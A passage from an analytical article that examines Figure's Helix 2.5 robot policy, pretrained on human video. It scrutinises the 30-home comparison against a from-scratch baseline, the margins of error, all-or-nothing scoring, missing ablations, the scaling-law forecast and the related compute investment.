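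Kareer and colleagues warn that methods of this kind tend to be brittle with small amounts of data, so many researchers add steps to make people and robots look or move more alike. Kareer's team added no such steps, apart from giving human and robot actions roughly the same format, and relied on a network already trained on plenty of robot data. Physical Intelligence, the company where most of the team worked, used only robot data for pretraining and introduced the human data during fine-tuning.

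Figure trained on human data first, the reverse of Physical Intelligence's order. Physical Intelligence's network could already control robots when it first trained on human video, so it could connect what people did to actions it could perform. Helix 2.5 had no robot recordings during pretraining with which to make that connection. It had to learn something from people that was general enough for a much narrower second stage to turn into robot movement.

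### What Figure has and has not disclosed

Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on Index alone, so the first stage included no robot recordings. It is unclear whether Figure used estimated poses, compressed codes, some combination of them, or an objective without actions, such as predicting the next frames of a video. The detailed articles by 腾讯科技 and 智东西 don't settle this, and they leave out several other basic facts.

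| Part of the recipe | What is known | What these articles leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Random starting weights, with the same model size in all four models that Figure used to study the effect of more data | Number of parameters, and whether the network still has separate fast and slow parts |
| Actions | Figure scored fine-tuned models on how well they predicted the robot's next actions | Whether the outputs are joint angles or hand poses, and whether they are tokens or continuous values |
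| Embodiment gap | Pretraining used only human data | What the network learned to predict, and how Figure related human movements to the robot |
| Task-specific data | It came from other locations and amounted to half of what a comparable Helix 02 policy needed | Hours, number of locations, and who or what recorded it |

After fine-tuning, Figure calculated the score for predicting the robot's actions. The score confirms that the finished policies predict those actions, but it doesn't show whether the network was pretrained on hand poses, compressed codes or future frames.

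Earlier Helix models provide some clues about Helix 2.5's action format. The first Helix had continuous outputs, according to Figure, and Helix 02 produced a target for every joint in the body. If Helix 2.5 also outputs joint targets, Figure must either convert people's movements into robot joint angles before pretraining, or pretrain the network to predict something else and then teach it to output joint targets during fine-tuning. Converting first would leave the network less to learn during fine-tuning. If Figure changed the output later, it wouldn't have to estimate millions of people's joint angles from video, but the network would have to learn from the robot recordings alone how far to move each joint to put a hand in a given place.

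It is also unclear how much of the Helix 02 design Helix 2.5 keeps. If it still passes its targets to System 0, the complete robot depends on the earlier human motion data and simulated practice as well as on Index. "Index alone" would then describe only the network that sets those targets, not the controller that keeps the robot upright.

The task-specific data most likely came from teleoperation. Figure used it for the first Helix, and training a policy to predict a robot's next actions normally takes recordings of such actions. The quantity is unknown, since half of what Helix 02 used could be ten hours per chore or several hundred. With ten hours, the robot would have to learn nearly everything about homes from Index, while several hundred hours from dozens of homes could teach it a fair amount about how homes vary without Index.

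### Starting without a vision-language model

Kareer and colleagues explain that most recent robot policies take over both the design and the weights of a vision-language model and then learn to control a robot. Helix 02 started this way too, according to 极客公园's Chinese report *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

Figure started Helix 2.5 from random weights, so the model began without the internet knowledge that let the first Helix connect a toy cactus with deserts. It has to learn even basic visual skills, such as telling where one object ends and another begins, from Index. It can learn words only from the text Figure includes in training.

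Some internet knowledge may still reach Helix 2.5 through the video captions. Figure generates them by machine, probably with a model that learned from the internet. If the captions are part of pretraining, Helix 2.5 could learn from that model's descriptions without inheriting any of its weights. This knowledge would be limited, though, because a caption for someone folding a towel is unlikely to mention unrelated subjects such as deserts.

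Web data is a poor match for a robot's work. Kareer and colleagues note that it has no explicit actions and looks quite different from what a robot's own cameras record. A photograph of a neatly made bed won't teach a network how the duvet slides when someone pulls one corner. Index shows people handling bedding, filmed from roughly the viewpoint the robot will have.

Starting from random weights also lets Figure choose the size, speed and camera inputs that suit the robot, rather than inherit someone else's design. According to Figure, the first Helix used an open-weight vision-language model that was too slow to produce the movements itself. Without knowing the new model's size, we can't tell whether Figure took advantage of this freedom.

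Starting from random weights is useful for research mainly because it makes the source of the improvement easier to identify. If Helix 2.5 had started from a vision-language model, some of its success in new homes might have come from millions of internet photographs of bedrooms. Its first stage used only Index, so pretraining can't have brought in that knowledge except through something like the captions.

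The three chores don't test much of the knowledge Figure gave up. A policy that puts every toy in a basket needs to recognise toys, but it doesn't need to distinguish a dinosaur from the others. A request such as "put away everything except the puzzle I'm still doing" would better test whether the missing knowledge matters.

The reported results also don't show whether starting from random weights was the better choice. Testing this would require a policy that started from a vision-language model, skipped Index and then trained on the same task-specific data. Helix 02 can't serve as that comparison because its training data came from the places where the robot would work. Figure's from-scratch baseline had neither kind of pretraining, so comparing against it can show the value of Index over no pretraining, but not over the vision-language model that Figure used before.

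## The controlled test in 30 homes

To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained a second policy without it for each chore: towels, toys and beds. These from-scratch baselines began fine-tuning with random weights. Figure then tested both versions of each policy in the 30 homes, running 140 trials per version for each chore, for a total of 840.

### One difference between the policies

According to 腾讯科技, only the starting weights differed. Figure used the same network architecture, optimisation method, task-specific data, evaluation and hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how far each step moves the weights.

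智东西 reports that Figure ran the comparison to find out whether the robot's ability in new homes came from Index or from the task-specific data. If Helix 2.5 had also had a larger network or more towel recordings, it would have been impossible to tell which change improved the folding.

Both policies trained on the same task-specific data, which also reduces the effect of luck on the comparison. If a table in the towel recordings happens to be much like one in a test home, both policies benefit and the gap between them changes little. The same applies to the test objects, so the comparison would still hold if Figure's check for overlap missed a few familiar towels.

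Only Helix 2.5 trained on Index, and with tens of thousands of people filming at home, some popular toys probably appear in it. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having seen particular objects before, rather than from a general skill at handling new ones. This isn't really a flaw in the comparison, because Index is partly meant to provide familiarity with common household objects.

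### What counted as a success

Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore by itself and within the time limit, and it gave no partial credit. The rules below combine the accounts of 박정환 and 腾讯科技.

| Chore | Finished when | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in the basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | All four towels are folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel |
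| Making beds | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet are in the top third of the bed, and the duvet is flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet |

A robot that put away 14 toys but missed the fifteenth failed the trial, as did one that folded four towels neatly but left one on the table.

The time limits total 13 to 15 minutes for the toys, 12 for the towels and four for the bed. 极客公园 confirms that running over time counted as a failure. It is less clear whether each toy had its own one-minute limit or the robot could use time saved on one toy to look for another. The second interpretation is more forgiving, because spending more than a minute on a toy behind a chair wouldn't by itself end the trial.

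The time limits left room for mistakes on either reading. In the demonstration videos that 智东西 describes, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half and folded four towels in a little over five minutes. A robot working at that speed could drop a towel, step back and try again without failing. The success rate therefore measures how often the robot eventually finished the task, which is more useful to know for housework than how often it managed every grasp the first time.

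Figure also graded the quality of the result. According to 박정환, the grade for a folded towel depended on the distance between its corners, and the grade for bedding on its position and alignment. Neither 박정환 nor the news reports give the minimum passing grade. A lenient threshold would raise both policies' success rates, but probably more for the policy that folds worse.

If a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Viewers of robot demonstrations often can't tell how much help the robot received, and this rule removes that doubt for the successful trials. But the results also depend partly on the judgment of whoever decides when to step in. An anxious observer might stop a robot that was leaning awkwardly over a bed but would have recovered.

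### Starting layouts and blinding

Before each trial, staff scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, put the towels down without controlling their direction or creases, or pulled the bedding out of place. As a result, no two trials started with exactly the same arrangement. Staff did not mark positions on the floor and return every toy to its mark, as researchers often do in a laboratory.

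Fixed positions make a comparison more precise, because both policies face the same problem, but they also make the test less like a home, where toys end up in different places each time. Figure used the same reset procedure for both policies but didn't match the arrangements trial by trial, so one policy will sometimes have had an easier arrangement than the other. Over 140 trials these differences should mostly cancel out, provided that the people scattering the objects didn't favour either policy.

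Both 智东西 and 爱范儿 report that the evaluation was blind, but neither explains who was kept unaware of what. At least three jobs could introduce bias: laying out the objects, deciding when to stop the robot and judging the finished chore. Blinding the person who lays out the objects is easy, since a colleague can load the weights without saying which policy they belong to. Blinding the person who stops the robot is much harder. The baseline failed eleven times out of twelve, so anyone who watched a few trials could probably guess which policy was running, and might then stop the baseline sooner.

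Figure could have had someone score photographs of the finished beds without seeing the robot move, but the reports don't say whether it did. They also don't give the order of the trials. If Figure ran all the baseline trials first and all the Helix 2.5 trials later, changes in daylight, the condition of the robots' hands or the staff's practice could have affected one policy more than the other. Alternating between the policies in each home would have avoided this.

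These gaps could plausibly shift the results by a few points, but they are very unlikely to account for the difference Figure found. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 202 more trials than the baseline, and success is easy to judge in most trials, as when a toy is either in the basket or on the floor.

### The counts

| Chore | From-scratch baseline | Helix 2.5 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54 |
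| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 35 |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 56 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | 48 |

Figure's text gives the baseline's overall success rate as 9%, as 박정환 noticed, although its chart shows 35 successes in 420 trials, which is 8.3%. In later coverage, Fox and IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), a short Chinese news item, give 8%, while 极客公园, 腾讯科技 and Salvador give 9%. Averaging the rates for the three chores also gives 8.3%, because each chore had the same number of trials. The 9% may be a rounding mistake.

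The discrepancy matters only for ratios. 爱范儿 writes that pretraining raised the success rate by 522%, which is the increase from 9% to 56%. Calculated from the counts, the increase is 577%, which means 6.8 times as many successes. Both ratios are sensitive to small changes because the baseline is so low. Five more baseline successes would have lowered the ratio from 6.8 to 5.9, but narrowed the gap only from 48 to 47 percentage points.

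The baseline policy, which had never trained on Index, still succeeded 35 times. Sixteen of those successes were beds made in homes where Figure had recorded nothing. The policy must therefore have learned something from the task-specific data that carried over to unfamiliar rooms, though not reliably enough to finish most chores.

Helix 2.5 did better on all three tasks, which are fairly different. Toys are mostly solid and spread around a room, while towels change shape but stay in one place. With a bed, the robot has to handle large pieces of cloth and walk around furniture. If pretraining had helped with only one kind of problem, say by teaching the network to recognise the corner of a cloth, the toy results should have hardly changed.

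### How precise is 56%?

Even if nothing about the robot or the homes changed, another 420 trials would not produce exactly 237 successes. If each trial is independent of the others, like a separate toss of a weighted coin, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436/420) ≈ 0.047,

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of trials. That is about 5 percentage points either way, so the range runs from 52% to 61%. The same formula gives the baseline a margin of 2.6 points, or a range of 6% to 11%.

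The trials weren't independent, though, because many of them took place in the same home. If Figure spread them evenly, each policy had about 14 trials per home, four or five for each chore. Once the robot has failed to get around a bed pushed against a wall, a second failure with that bed adds little information about beds in general. Trials in different homes may also have shared the same toys and towels, but the reports don't specify this.

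Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with a number called the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results within a home are no more alike than results from different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home turns out the same way. With *m* trials per home, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

For *m* = 14, the margin widens from 5 points to 7 if ρ is 0.1, and to between 10 and 11 if ρ is 0.3. If ρ were 1, the 420 trials would count as only 30 independent trials, one for each home, and the margin would be 18 points.

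The extreme case, in which the robot either always succeeded or always failed in a given home, can be ruled out. 爱范儿 reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, who leads AI at Figure, both stressed in the launch video that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. If each home had been all or nothing, the overall success rate would have been 100%. On its own, the statement isn't very impressive, because one success in 14 attempts in each home would satisfy it.

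Estimating ρ requires the results for each home, which none of the coverage gives. Those results would also show whether the failures were spread evenly across homes or concentrated in a few difficult ones. The difference matters to buyers, because if failures are spread evenly, every owner gets a robot that fails about half the time, whereas if they are concentrated, most owners get a fairly good robot and some get a useless one.

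Adding homes would have reduced the margin of error more than adding trials in the same 30 homes. With a ρ of 0.3, spreading the same 420 trials over 140 homes, three in each, would have given a margin of about 6 points instead of 10 or 11. Renting another 110 homes would have cost much more than repeating the trials in the first 30.

The conclusion that Helix 2.5 did better than the baseline still holds. Even with the margins for ρ = 1, Helix 2.5's range would start at 39% and the baseline's would end at 18%. The two policies also worked in the same homes. If those homes happened to be easy, both rates are probably too high, but this affects the comparison less than it affects either rate alone.

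Helix 2.5's success rate on each chore has a margin of error of about 8 points, before accounting for trials that shared a home, so the test can't establish that the robot was better at making beds (67%) than at folding towels (62%). It did worse with toys, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

These calculations leave out the randomness in training. Training begins with random weights and goes through the recordings in a random order, so training the same network twice produces two somewhat different policies. Figure tested only one checkpoint per chore, and more trials with that checkpoint would only measure more precisely how good its weights are. Another training run might have given 50% or 62%. The same large improvement in three chores is unlikely to be explained by a lucky run, but the three policies share one pretraining run, so they are not fully independent evidence. Repeating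 the fine-tuning a few times would have taken fairly little compute, but testing each resulting policy in 30 homes would have been a lot of work.

### Fourteen toys in a row

The all-or-nothing rule has a large effect on how the results look. Suppose there are 14 toys, and the robot has the same chance, *q*, of putting each one away, whatever happened with the others. It tidies the whole room with probability *q*¹⁴. Working backwards from the two success rates gives

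baseline: *q* = 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.81
Helix 2.5: *q* = 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94.

On these assumptions, the baseline puts away 81% of toys and Helix 2.5 puts away 94%. In an average trial, the baseline would leave two or three toys on the floor and Helix 2.5 would leave about one, so both would mostly tidy the room. Their success rates differ much more, at 5% for the baseline and 40% for Helix 2.5, because the small difference in the chance of putting away each toy compounds over 14 toys.

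The same calculation works for the other chores if a bed counts as four parts (two pillows and two sides of the duvet). The calculation is rougher for beds than for toys because the duvet must also be flat.

| Chore | Parts | Baseline, per part | Helix 2.5, per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 54% | 89% |
| Making beds | 4 | 58% | 91% |

Of Helix 2.5's chores, picking up toys has the lowest success rate for the whole chore but the highest for each part. The whole-chore rate is probably low because the robot has to pick up 14 toys without a miss, not because it is worse at picking up a toy than at folding a towel.

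By the same calculation, a robot that puts away four out of five toys could still have the baseline's 5% success rate. All-or-nothing scoring also barely distinguishes between weak policies. A policy that put away half of the toys would tidy the whole room about once in 16,000 attempts, so it would score 0% in this test, the same as a policy that never moved.

Pretraining still makes a substantial difference when measured per item. It cuts the share of toys left out from 19% to 6%, and the failure rate per towel from 46% to 11%. "Three to four times fewer mistakes" describes the change in the policy better than "nearly seven times as many successes", because the success ratio depends on how many items Figure put in each trial. With seven toys instead of 14, the same two policies would have tidied 22% and 63% of rooms, a ratio of less than three.

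Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so the true rates per toy could differ a lot from 81% and 94%. If most failures happen because the robot loses its balance and someone steps in, every remaining toy in those trials counts as lost, and the rates per toy are lower. If instead each failed trial has only one toy that the robot can't put away, perhaps a ball that has rolled under the sofa, the baseline would put away 93% of toys and Helix 2.5 would put away 96%, a gap of only three points.

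A count of toys in the basket at the end of each trial would settle the matter. Figure's judges needed that information to score the trials, so it presumably exists.

Both ways of scoring are valid. The whole-chore rate matters to a resident who wants every toy picked up, but it depends on the length of the chore as well as on what the network learned from Index. The rate for the smaller steps is a better measure of that learning.

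### Comparisons that are missing

腾讯科技 reports Figure's view that the gap directly measures Index's contribution because pretraining was the only variable. That is true of Index compared with no pretraining, but few engineers would train a robot without any pretraining. Figure reported no test in the 30 homes of a policy that started from a vision-language model or one pretrained on robot recordings. Index would look like a modest improvement on existing methods if either had reached 50%, but a breakthrough if both had stopped at 15%. We can't tell from the 8% result which is closer to the truth.

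Identical hyperparameters don't guarantee a fair comparison, either. A network that starts from random weights usually needs larger or more numerous training steps than one that only needs adapting. A network big enough to absorb millions of videos may also be too big for a small set of towel recordings, which it can memorise without learning anything that works on another table. If Figure chose its settings to suit the pretrained network, the baseline was at a disadvantage, and a from-scratch policy with its own settings might have done better than 8%, though by an unknown amount. An experiment can hold the settings constant or give each policy its best settings, and thorough experiments report both.

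The comparison also covers only one quantity of task-specific data, at which Figure found a 48-point gap between Helix 2.5 and the baseline. With ten times as many recordings from ten times as many homes, the baseline would probably improve more than Helix 2.5, because it has more left to learn. With fewer recordings, the gap could widen, or it could disappear as both policies fail.

The test also doesn't establish what in Index caused the improvement. Helix 2.5 had more data and far more computation than the baseline, which skipped the longer of the two training stages. Some of the improvement may come from general visual skills, such as judging distance or following an object as the camera moves. The network could perhaps have learned those from any large collection of video, including films or footage from cars. Each test chore makes up at most 1.90% of Index, but that doesn't settle whether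 the improvement came from human behaviour or from video in general. Adding a third policy, pretrained on an equal amount of video with no hands in it, would have separated the two explanations.

Physical Intelligence used a more informative design for π0.5, an earlier robot policy. It trained several versions, leaving a different kind of data out of each. One version was trained without images and text from the web, another without recordings from stationary robots the company had placed in many other homes, and a third without the company's older collection of recordings from other types of robot.

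| Version of π0.5 | Success rate, familiar conditions | Followed instructions, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 80% |
| Without other types of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 33% |

These results show that recordings from many homes mattered most, and that web data made almost no difference in familiar conditions but a noticeable one in unfamiliar conditions. Figure's test has only the equivalent of the first row and a row with everything removed, so it shows that Index as a whole helps this network a great deal, but not whether the cooking videos, the warehouse videos or the number of kitchens made the difference.

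The web data result also raises some doubt about Figure's decision to start Helix 2.5 from random weights, which gave up that kind of knowledge. The two tests are too different to say that Helix 2.5 would have gained the same 14 points, particularly as its chores hardly depend on instructions, but the result is still a reason to want the missing comparison.

### Thirty rented homes, three chores

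The margin of error describes chance variation among homes like the 30 Figure rented. It does not apply to homes in general, because Figure chose these homes and they were all around San Francisco Bay. Beds, bedrooms and bedding vary more around the world than they do there. A bunk bed, a futon on the floor or a bed with sheets and blankets instead of a duvet would need different movements, and the bed-making rule, with its two pillows and duvet corners, would not apply to some of them.

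Rented homes may also be easier than occupied ones. Figure didn't modify the homes for the evaluation, but 爱范儿 points out that rented homes may not have all the clutter of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet, charging cables between the sofa cushions and toys blocking a route that was clear an hour earlier. A writer at 极客公园 thought the homes in the footage still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms. Figure's staff made a mess before each trial, but they used toys they had picked out beforehand. A robot in a family's living room would also have to decide whether a sock, a remote control or half a biscuit belongs in the basket.

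腾讯科技 reports that Figure picked the three chores because each combines seeing, walking, handling and whole-body control in real time. The chores are forgiving in other ways. A dropped towel doesn't break, none of the chores involves liquids, heat, blades or anything heavy, and each ends in a state that is easy to check. 爱范儿's writer was disappointed to see only three, and would have liked the robot to wipe mirrors, put food away or cook. Index includes plenty of cooking and cleaning, so those chores should also benefit if broad human experience carries over as Figure believes, but Figure has reported no results for them.

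The choice of chores also affects the size of the gap. Both policies would succeed nearly every time on a very easy chore and fail on a very hard one. Pretraining makes the most visible difference on chores of medium difficulty, such as those with towels and beds, where a moderately better policy goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Nothing suggests that Figure tried a dozen chores and published the best three, but it didn't announce its chores and rules in advance, as medical researchers do to guard against suspicion of selective reporting.

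Figure trained both policies, rented the homes, ran and scored the trials, and published the results, while committing billions of dollars to the idea those results support. To its credit, it published a strict scoring rule and exact counts, including 183 failures by its own best model. It also cautioned, as Salvador notes, that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. An outside group could repeat the comparison without access to Index, but it would need to borrow a few robots and both sets of weights, choose its own homes, and decide for itself when to stop a trial.

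## How prediction error fell as Index grew

The test in the 30 homes only compared a policy pretrained on Index with one that had never trained on it. To measure how much a larger Index would help, Figure pretrained the same network on four different amounts of Index data, fine-tuned each version and measured how well it predicted a robot's movements. The prediction error fell each time the data doubled, and Figure forecast the result of the largest run before starting it.

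### Four sizes of Index

The four training sets held one, two, four and eight units of data, according to 极客公园, which doesn't say how many hours make a unit. 腾讯科技 adds that the sets were nested, so each larger set contained all of the previous one plus an equal amount of new data. This makes the comparison cleaner, because with four separate samples, one might by chance have had more kitchens or sharper video, and the effect of that difference could have been mistaken for an effect of size.

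Figure kept the model size constant and fine-tuned all four networks on the same task-specific data. It then compared their validation loss, the prediction error on recordings held back from training. 智东西 reports that this error was in predicting actions.

Figure pretrained the networks only on video of people but measured their loss on a robot's actions. This is a good measure because a lower loss means that something in the human video carried over to the robot. Loss on held-out human video could have fallen just because the networks got better at predicting people.

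The networks pretrained on more data may also have trained for longer. The Chinese accounts report that model size and fine-tuning were constant, but not how long each pretraining run lasted. If each network went through its training set once, the largest run took eight times as many training steps as the smallest. If the extra steps account for part of the improvement, Figure could get some of it by training for longer on video it already has.

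### What a power law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data, engineers often use a power law:

L(D) = E + A·D^(−α)

- L(D) is the validation loss after pretraining on an amount of data D.
- D is the amount of data, here in units of the smallest training set.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited Index data. It is above zero partly because people do the same chore in different ways, so nobody could predict every movement. A network that is too small also raises the floor.
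- A is the part of the loss above the floor when D = 1.
- α (alpha) sets how fast that part shrinks as the data grows.

Here is an example with invented numbers. If E = 0.02, A = 0.01 and α = 0.3, the losses are:

| Data, D | Loss, L(D) | Fall since the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0300 | – |
| 2 | 0.0281 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 0.0266 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.0254 | 0.0012 |

Each doubling of the data reduces the loss by 81% as much as the previous doubling did, because 2^(−0.3) = 0.81. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about ten times as much data. If α were 0.1 instead of 0.3, it would take about a thousand times as much.

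### How much the forecast proves

None of the three Chinese accounts gives the formula Figure fitted. 中财网's *Figure Helix 2.5突破零样本泛化* (2026), a short item from a Chinese financial news site, cites analysts who call the relationship a strict power law. The analysts also write that "performance" follows this law, but Figure measured loss, so their description of the formula is not very reliable.

If Figure used the power law above, it had three constants to choose (E, A and α) and three completed runs to choose them from. Three runs fix three constants exactly. Because the data doubles each time, the forecast needs only the first two falls:

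next fall = (second fall)² / (first fall) = 0.0015² / 0.0019 ≈ 0.0012.

Such a curve would perfectly fit any three losses that fall by shrinking amounts, so the first three runs are no evidence for the law, and only the fourth tests it.

Figure's forecast did very well on that test. Its error was 0.54% of the range (the total drop in loss from the smallest run to the largest). In the invented example, the range is 0.0046, so an error of the same percentage would be 0.000025.

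Measuring the miss against the whole range makes the forecast look slightly better than it was, because Figure already knew the loss at four units and had to predict only the last fall. If each fall was smaller than the one before, the last was at most a third of the range, so the miss was at least 1.6% of that last fall, which is still accurate.

The forecast is also more accurate than one would expect if chance affected the losses much. If chance had raised the second loss in the example by just 0.0001, the forecast would have been off by about 0.00025, ten times Figure's error. Either repeated runs of this network give almost identical losses, or Figure fitted a simpler curve that is less sensitive to such variation, or Figure got lucky. Repeating each run with different random starting weights would show which.

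A forecast this close doesn't necessarily show that the loss follows a power law, either. A simpler formula subtracts the same amount from the loss at every doubling. Fitted to the first three losses in the example, it would miss the fourth by 11% of the range, so a miss of 0.54% would clearly rule it out. But if Figure's three falls in loss were nearly equal, both formulas would have forecast the fourth run well. Their forecasts would then differ little for the next doubling but a great deal over the next ten.

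The text of the three accounts also doesn't include how much the loss fell or where it started. 智东西 reports that the forecast was right to four decimal places. If that means an error below 0.0001, the whole range of losses was below 0.0001/0.0054, or about 0.019. A fall of that size would be large from a starting loss of 0.03 but trivial from a starting loss of 1.

### Earlier scaling laws for robots

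Figure calls its result the first human-to-robot transfer scaling law measured on a humanoid, a claim that would be wrong without its qualifiers.

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, an earlier paper, reports power laws like those in language modelling, both for networks that imitate behaviour and for networks that predict how their surroundings will change. The constants in these laws depended heavily on details such as the tokenizer, which splits the input into pieces. Figure therefore can't use an α measured on someone else's robot, and its own α may change when it redesigns the network.

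According to 极客公园, the robotics startup Generalist made scaling laws central to its story before Figure did. When Generalist released its GEN-0 model in 2025, it showed how results on later tasks depended on pretraining data, model size and computation. Figure's experiment did not vary model size or computation separately. GEN-1 and GEN-1.5 increased both data and model size further.

The closest precedent for learning from human video is *EgoScale*, an NVIDIA study published in February 2026, seven months before Helix 2.5. It pretrained a model on more than 20,000 hours of egocentric video with detailed hand tracking, then used it to control robotic hands. Software converted 21 tracked points on each human hand into angles for the 22 joints of a robot hand, according to Labellerr's *How NVIDIA EgoScale Trains Robots Using Human Hand Movements*. This paired the video with actions in roughly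 the robot's format.

NVIDIA's team trained on five amounts of data, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the simpler kind of formula, in which every doubling subtracts the same amount, here about 0.002. Labellerr defines D as hours, but the loss at 20,000 hours would then be negative, which is impossible for an average error of this kind. With D in thousands of hours, the loss falls from 0.024 to 0.015, which makes sense.

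Even with the right units, the formula can't hold forever, because it gives a prediction error of zero at about 3 million hours. The constants are rounded, so the true crossing point could be anywhere from under 1 million to about 18 million hours. Index may already hold millions of hours of uploads, so the straight line that works well up to 20,000 hours may stop fitting within the range that matters to Figure.

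The fit has an R² of 0.9983, so the line accounts for 99.83% of the variation in loss among the five runs. A high R² doesn't prove that the trend is a straight line, though. The four invented losses above come from a curve, yet a straight line through them has an R² of 0.99. Forecasting a run, as Figure did, is a harder test than fitting a line to finished runs.

In other respects, *EgoScale* has the stronger evidence. It covers a twentyfold range of data, compared with Figure's eightfold range, and it found that the loss correlated strongly with how well real robots performed. However, it measured loss on held-out human video, while Figure measured it on robot actions.

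Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also studied how data and model size affect humanoid control, in *Unveiling the Impact of Data and Model Scaling on High-Level Control*. They described human video and motion recordings as an abundant, free source of data. BestHub's *Beyond SONIC*, a summary on a technical website, describes a power law for a humanoid motion controller trained on recordings of human movement. That controller copies movements such as dances but doesn't handle household objects.

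*EgoScale* had already shown that more human video improves a robot policy in a predictable way. Figure mainly added a measurement of the effect on a humanoid's own actions and a forecast of one result. Its claim to be first is plausible if limited to whole-body humanoids that learn chores from video of people.

### Lower loss and finished chores

The accounts of the experiment include no success rates in homes for the four data sizes, and it is unclear from them whether Helix 2.5 was the network trained on eight units. They therefore don't show how success at household chores varies with the amount of Index data.

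Figure could compute loss without robots or homes, and averaging it over a great many recorded moments can reveal small differences. Testing the three smaller networks as thoroughly as Helix 2.5 would have taken another 1,260 trials. Even then, a real improvement from 52% to 56% would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

Loss gives every recorded moment the same weight, though some moments matter more to completing a chore. Folding four towels takes the robot about five minutes, or 60,000 steps if Helix 2.5 runs at the earlier models' 200 steps a second. If the robot has to pinch a corner eight times, for half a second each, those pinches take up 800 steps, or 1.3% of the total. A network that improved only at carrying and smoothing cloth would have a lower loss and might still drop just as many corners.

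A low loss on recorded demonstrations also doesn't guarantee that the robot can recover from its own mistakes. If the held-out recordings came from the same rooms as the fine-tuning data, the loss measures prediction in familiar surroundings, and the forecast may have little relevance to new homes.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, the same fall in loss could greatly increase the share of chores finished at one stage of training and barely change it at another. If a room has 14 toys and success on each is independent, raising the success rate per toy from 94% to 96% raises the share of fully tidied rooms from 42% to 56%, but raising it from 50% to 60% leaves the share below 0.1%.

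Success can rise slowly as training data grows. BestHub describes a motion controller whose small version, trained on 200,000 frames of motion, succeeded 83% of the time on a standard test. Another version, trained on 2 billion frames, reached 90%. It gained seven percentage points from ten thousand times as much data, and its name suggests that it was also a larger network. Success at folding towels may respond quite differently to more data, but a smooth power law is compatible with gains this small.

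*EgoScale* gives the best reason to expect Figure's robots to perform better as loss falls, because it found that loss tracked robot performance. Figure could check this by testing the smallest and largest of its four networks in the same homes. If falling loss matters as much as Figure thinks, an eightfold difference in data should produce a performance gap large enough to detect with 420 trials of each network.

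### A $3.5 billion bet

Figure has made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion to further scaling under an agreement with Nscale, a company that supplies computing power for AI, 极客公园 reports. Nscale is due to start deploying the hardware in the second half of 2027. The long-term target is up to 100,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs, on which Figure would train later versions of Helix.

The commitment is more than three times the $1 billion minimum that Figure said in August it would spend on data and computing over the following year. It is also large compared with Figure's last funding round, which raised just over $1 billion. The Rundown AI's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* points to the long wait for the hardware and the large financial exposure, while the link between training scale and general physical ability remains uncertain.

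The four-run experiment supports only part of this bet. Training on more data requires more computation, but a purchase of this size makes most sense if Figure also plans much larger networks. 腾讯科技 notes that Figure kept model size constant, so the result doesn't show that a larger robot model would be better. Language models improved with size, and GEN-0 offers some evidence that robot models do too, but Figure hasn't published a curve showing how its own models' performance changes with size.

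The bet also relies on the curve holding far beyond the range that Figure measured. The successful forecast was for one doubling ahead. A hundredfold increase in data, which is how 爱范儿 interprets Figure's "100x" goal, takes between six and seven doublings. If video arrives at a constant rate, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so Figure has to keep raising the rate to prevent doublings from taking longer.

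Additional hours of video also need to add variety. The Rundown AI cites research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance improved roughly as a power law as they added new environments and objects, but more demonstrations in the same setting eventually helped little. Figure's nested sets presumably gained homes and objects along with hours, so its curve can't separate the effect of variety from that of hours. If the next hundred million videos come mostly from kitchens already in Index, the loss could level off earlier than the curve predicts.

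The amount of data needed for a reliable robot depends heavily on α. To tidy 90% of living rooms instead of 40%, the robot would have to cut its failures per toy from about 6% to 0.75%, again assuming each toy is independent. If failures shrink in proportion to the part of the loss above the floor, which is a generous assumption, Figure would need about 1,200 times as much data with the invented α of 0.3. With an α of 1, it would need eight to nine times as much, which Index could plausibly supply before Nscale's first chips arrive.

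## The comparison with Helix 02, the released footage and rivals' criticism

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02. According to 腾讯科技, a Helix 02 policy did the same work at a site where Figure had recorded the policy's training data. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task-specific data. Figure described this as halving what it takes to specify a behaviour and expanding the range of deployment thirtyfold.

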